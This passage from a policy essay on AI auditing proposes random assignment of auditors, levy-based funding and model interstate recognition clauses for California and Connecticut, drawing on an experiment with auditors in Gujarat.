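Gujarat had only one licensor, so the experiment shows how to stop firms from shopping for auditors, but not how to stop them from shopping for licensors. If the imagined Illinois amendment assigned auditors at random but let developers choose which state ran the draw, they would choose the state with the weakest pool of auditors. The state of use should therefore run the draw and include only auditors it has licensed or recognised.

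A random draw also needs enough qualified auditors. Gujarat had 42 firms in the first year of the experiment, whereas AI evaluators are few and specialised. Brundage and colleagues note that Apollo Research concentrates on deception, SecureBio on biological risks and Transluce on examining models from the inside. A state could draw one firm for each kind of risk and have them work as a team. If only two firms were qualified to assess biological risks, the developer would have a good idea of which one it would get, but it still couldn't drop one for being strict.

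Developers will object to sharing their secrets with an auditor they didn't choose. The statute should let them challenge an auditor for a real conflict of interest, such as work for a competitor, and have the licensor decide. If developers could reject auditors without giving a reason, they would soon be choosing their own auditors again.

Anthropic proposes random assignment mainly for high-stakes cases, and only among highly rated evaluators. Those ratings would be unreliable at first because they would be based on few reports, so a state might do better to choose at random from all licensed auditors and remove those that miss planted faults.

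### Who pays AI auditors now, and who could

AI evaluators are funded in several ways. Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI* describes his institute as a nonprofit think tank. The Decoder reports that it has raised $7.5 million, some of it from employees of AI companies. AVERI refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives but accepts usage credits from six companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. FAR.AI, another nonprofit, says in *We are committed to transparency* that it charges for its services to avoid subsidising private companies. Common Sense Media's institute for testing AI products takes money from Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation. It acknowledges that some funders make products it tests, and says it keeps full editorial independence.

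None of these arrangements would suit large-scale compulsory audits. Donations may not grow with the amount of work, and fees and grants from developers give evaluators a reason to be lenient. Testing a frontier model uses a great deal of computing, as METR's $400,000 inquiry showed, so an evaluator that relies on free credits has to worry about losing them.

A common fund, paid for by a levy on developers, would avoid most of this. Suppose five developers with combined revenue of $100 billion need ten audits a year at $5 million each. A levy of 0.05% of revenue would cover the $50 million. The fund could also buy usage credits at the normal price, so evaluators wouldn't need favours from the companies they test. Illinois already makes large developers share the running costs of its scheme, so it would have a way to collect the levy.

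Brundage and colleagues list pooled funding, levies and payment by insurers as possibilities, but recommend none of them because there is little evidence about which works best. Brundage has since suggested a rule under which "auditees can pay but not select", according to MINT Research. The results from Gujarat support such a rule, as long as the state also sets the fee and checks the auditors' work.

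### Clauses for two states

Suppose California and Connecticut both require audits and want to recognise each other's auditors. California could pass the clauses below, and Connecticut could pass the same text with the state names swapped.

1. An auditor licensed by Connecticut may carry out audits under this Act if the agency has found, within the past two years, that Connecticut's licensing terms and its enforcement of them are equivalent to California's or stricter. The agency must publish its reasons.
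2. Every audit must meet California's requirements for scope, access and evidence, whichever state licensed the auditor. An auditor that carries out an audit under this Act accepts California's power to discipline it.
3. Clause 1 does not apply to an auditor whose Connecticut licence depends on a licence from a third state.
4. The agency shall choose the auditor at random from those that are qualified and have no conflict of interest. The developer shall pay a fee set by the agency into a common fund, and the fund shall pay the auditor.
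5. An audit is valid only if the auditor certifies that it has received the previous auditor's open findings and unfinished tests. The previous auditor shall send them within five working days, despite any contract to the contrary. A finding remains open, including for later models, until an auditor has tested the correction.
6. The developer shall keep a copy of every model version that an auditor examines. The agency may repeat any part of the audit on that copy, and may test the current product without notice.
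7. If the agency finds an audit materially deficient, it may refuse the audit and shall give written reasons. The developer must then complete a new audit by a different auditor within 60 days.
8. Each state shall test its auditors with planted faults every year and publish how many each auditor found. Officials from either state may take part in the other's assessments of auditors.
9. If either state suspends an auditor, the suspension takes effect in both. The auditor may appeal to the state that imposed it.
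10. The agency may end recognition of Connecticut's licences with 30 days' notice. Recognition ends automatically if the agency does not renew its finding under clause 1.

Suppose the draw assigns a developer the auditor Birch in 2030 and Alder in 2031. Birch leaves an unresolved finding that users can get around the safeguard by using several accounts. Alder must obtain that finding and test the new model for the same weakness. If Alder skips the test and reports no problems, California can run the test on the stored copy and reject the audit, even if Connecticut is satisfied with Alder.

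Clause 1 is the most likely to fail. An agency that relied on Connecticut's auditors would find it awkward to declare Connecticut too lenient, especially if doing so would cause a shortage of auditors. It might renew its finding every two years with little scrutiny. Clauses 2 and 7 would still protect Californians, because they let California judge each audit by its own standards. Developers would probably oppose clause 4 most strongly. A legislature that had to drop it could still limit licensor shopping with the other clauses, but developers would go back to looking for the most agreeable auditor on the list.
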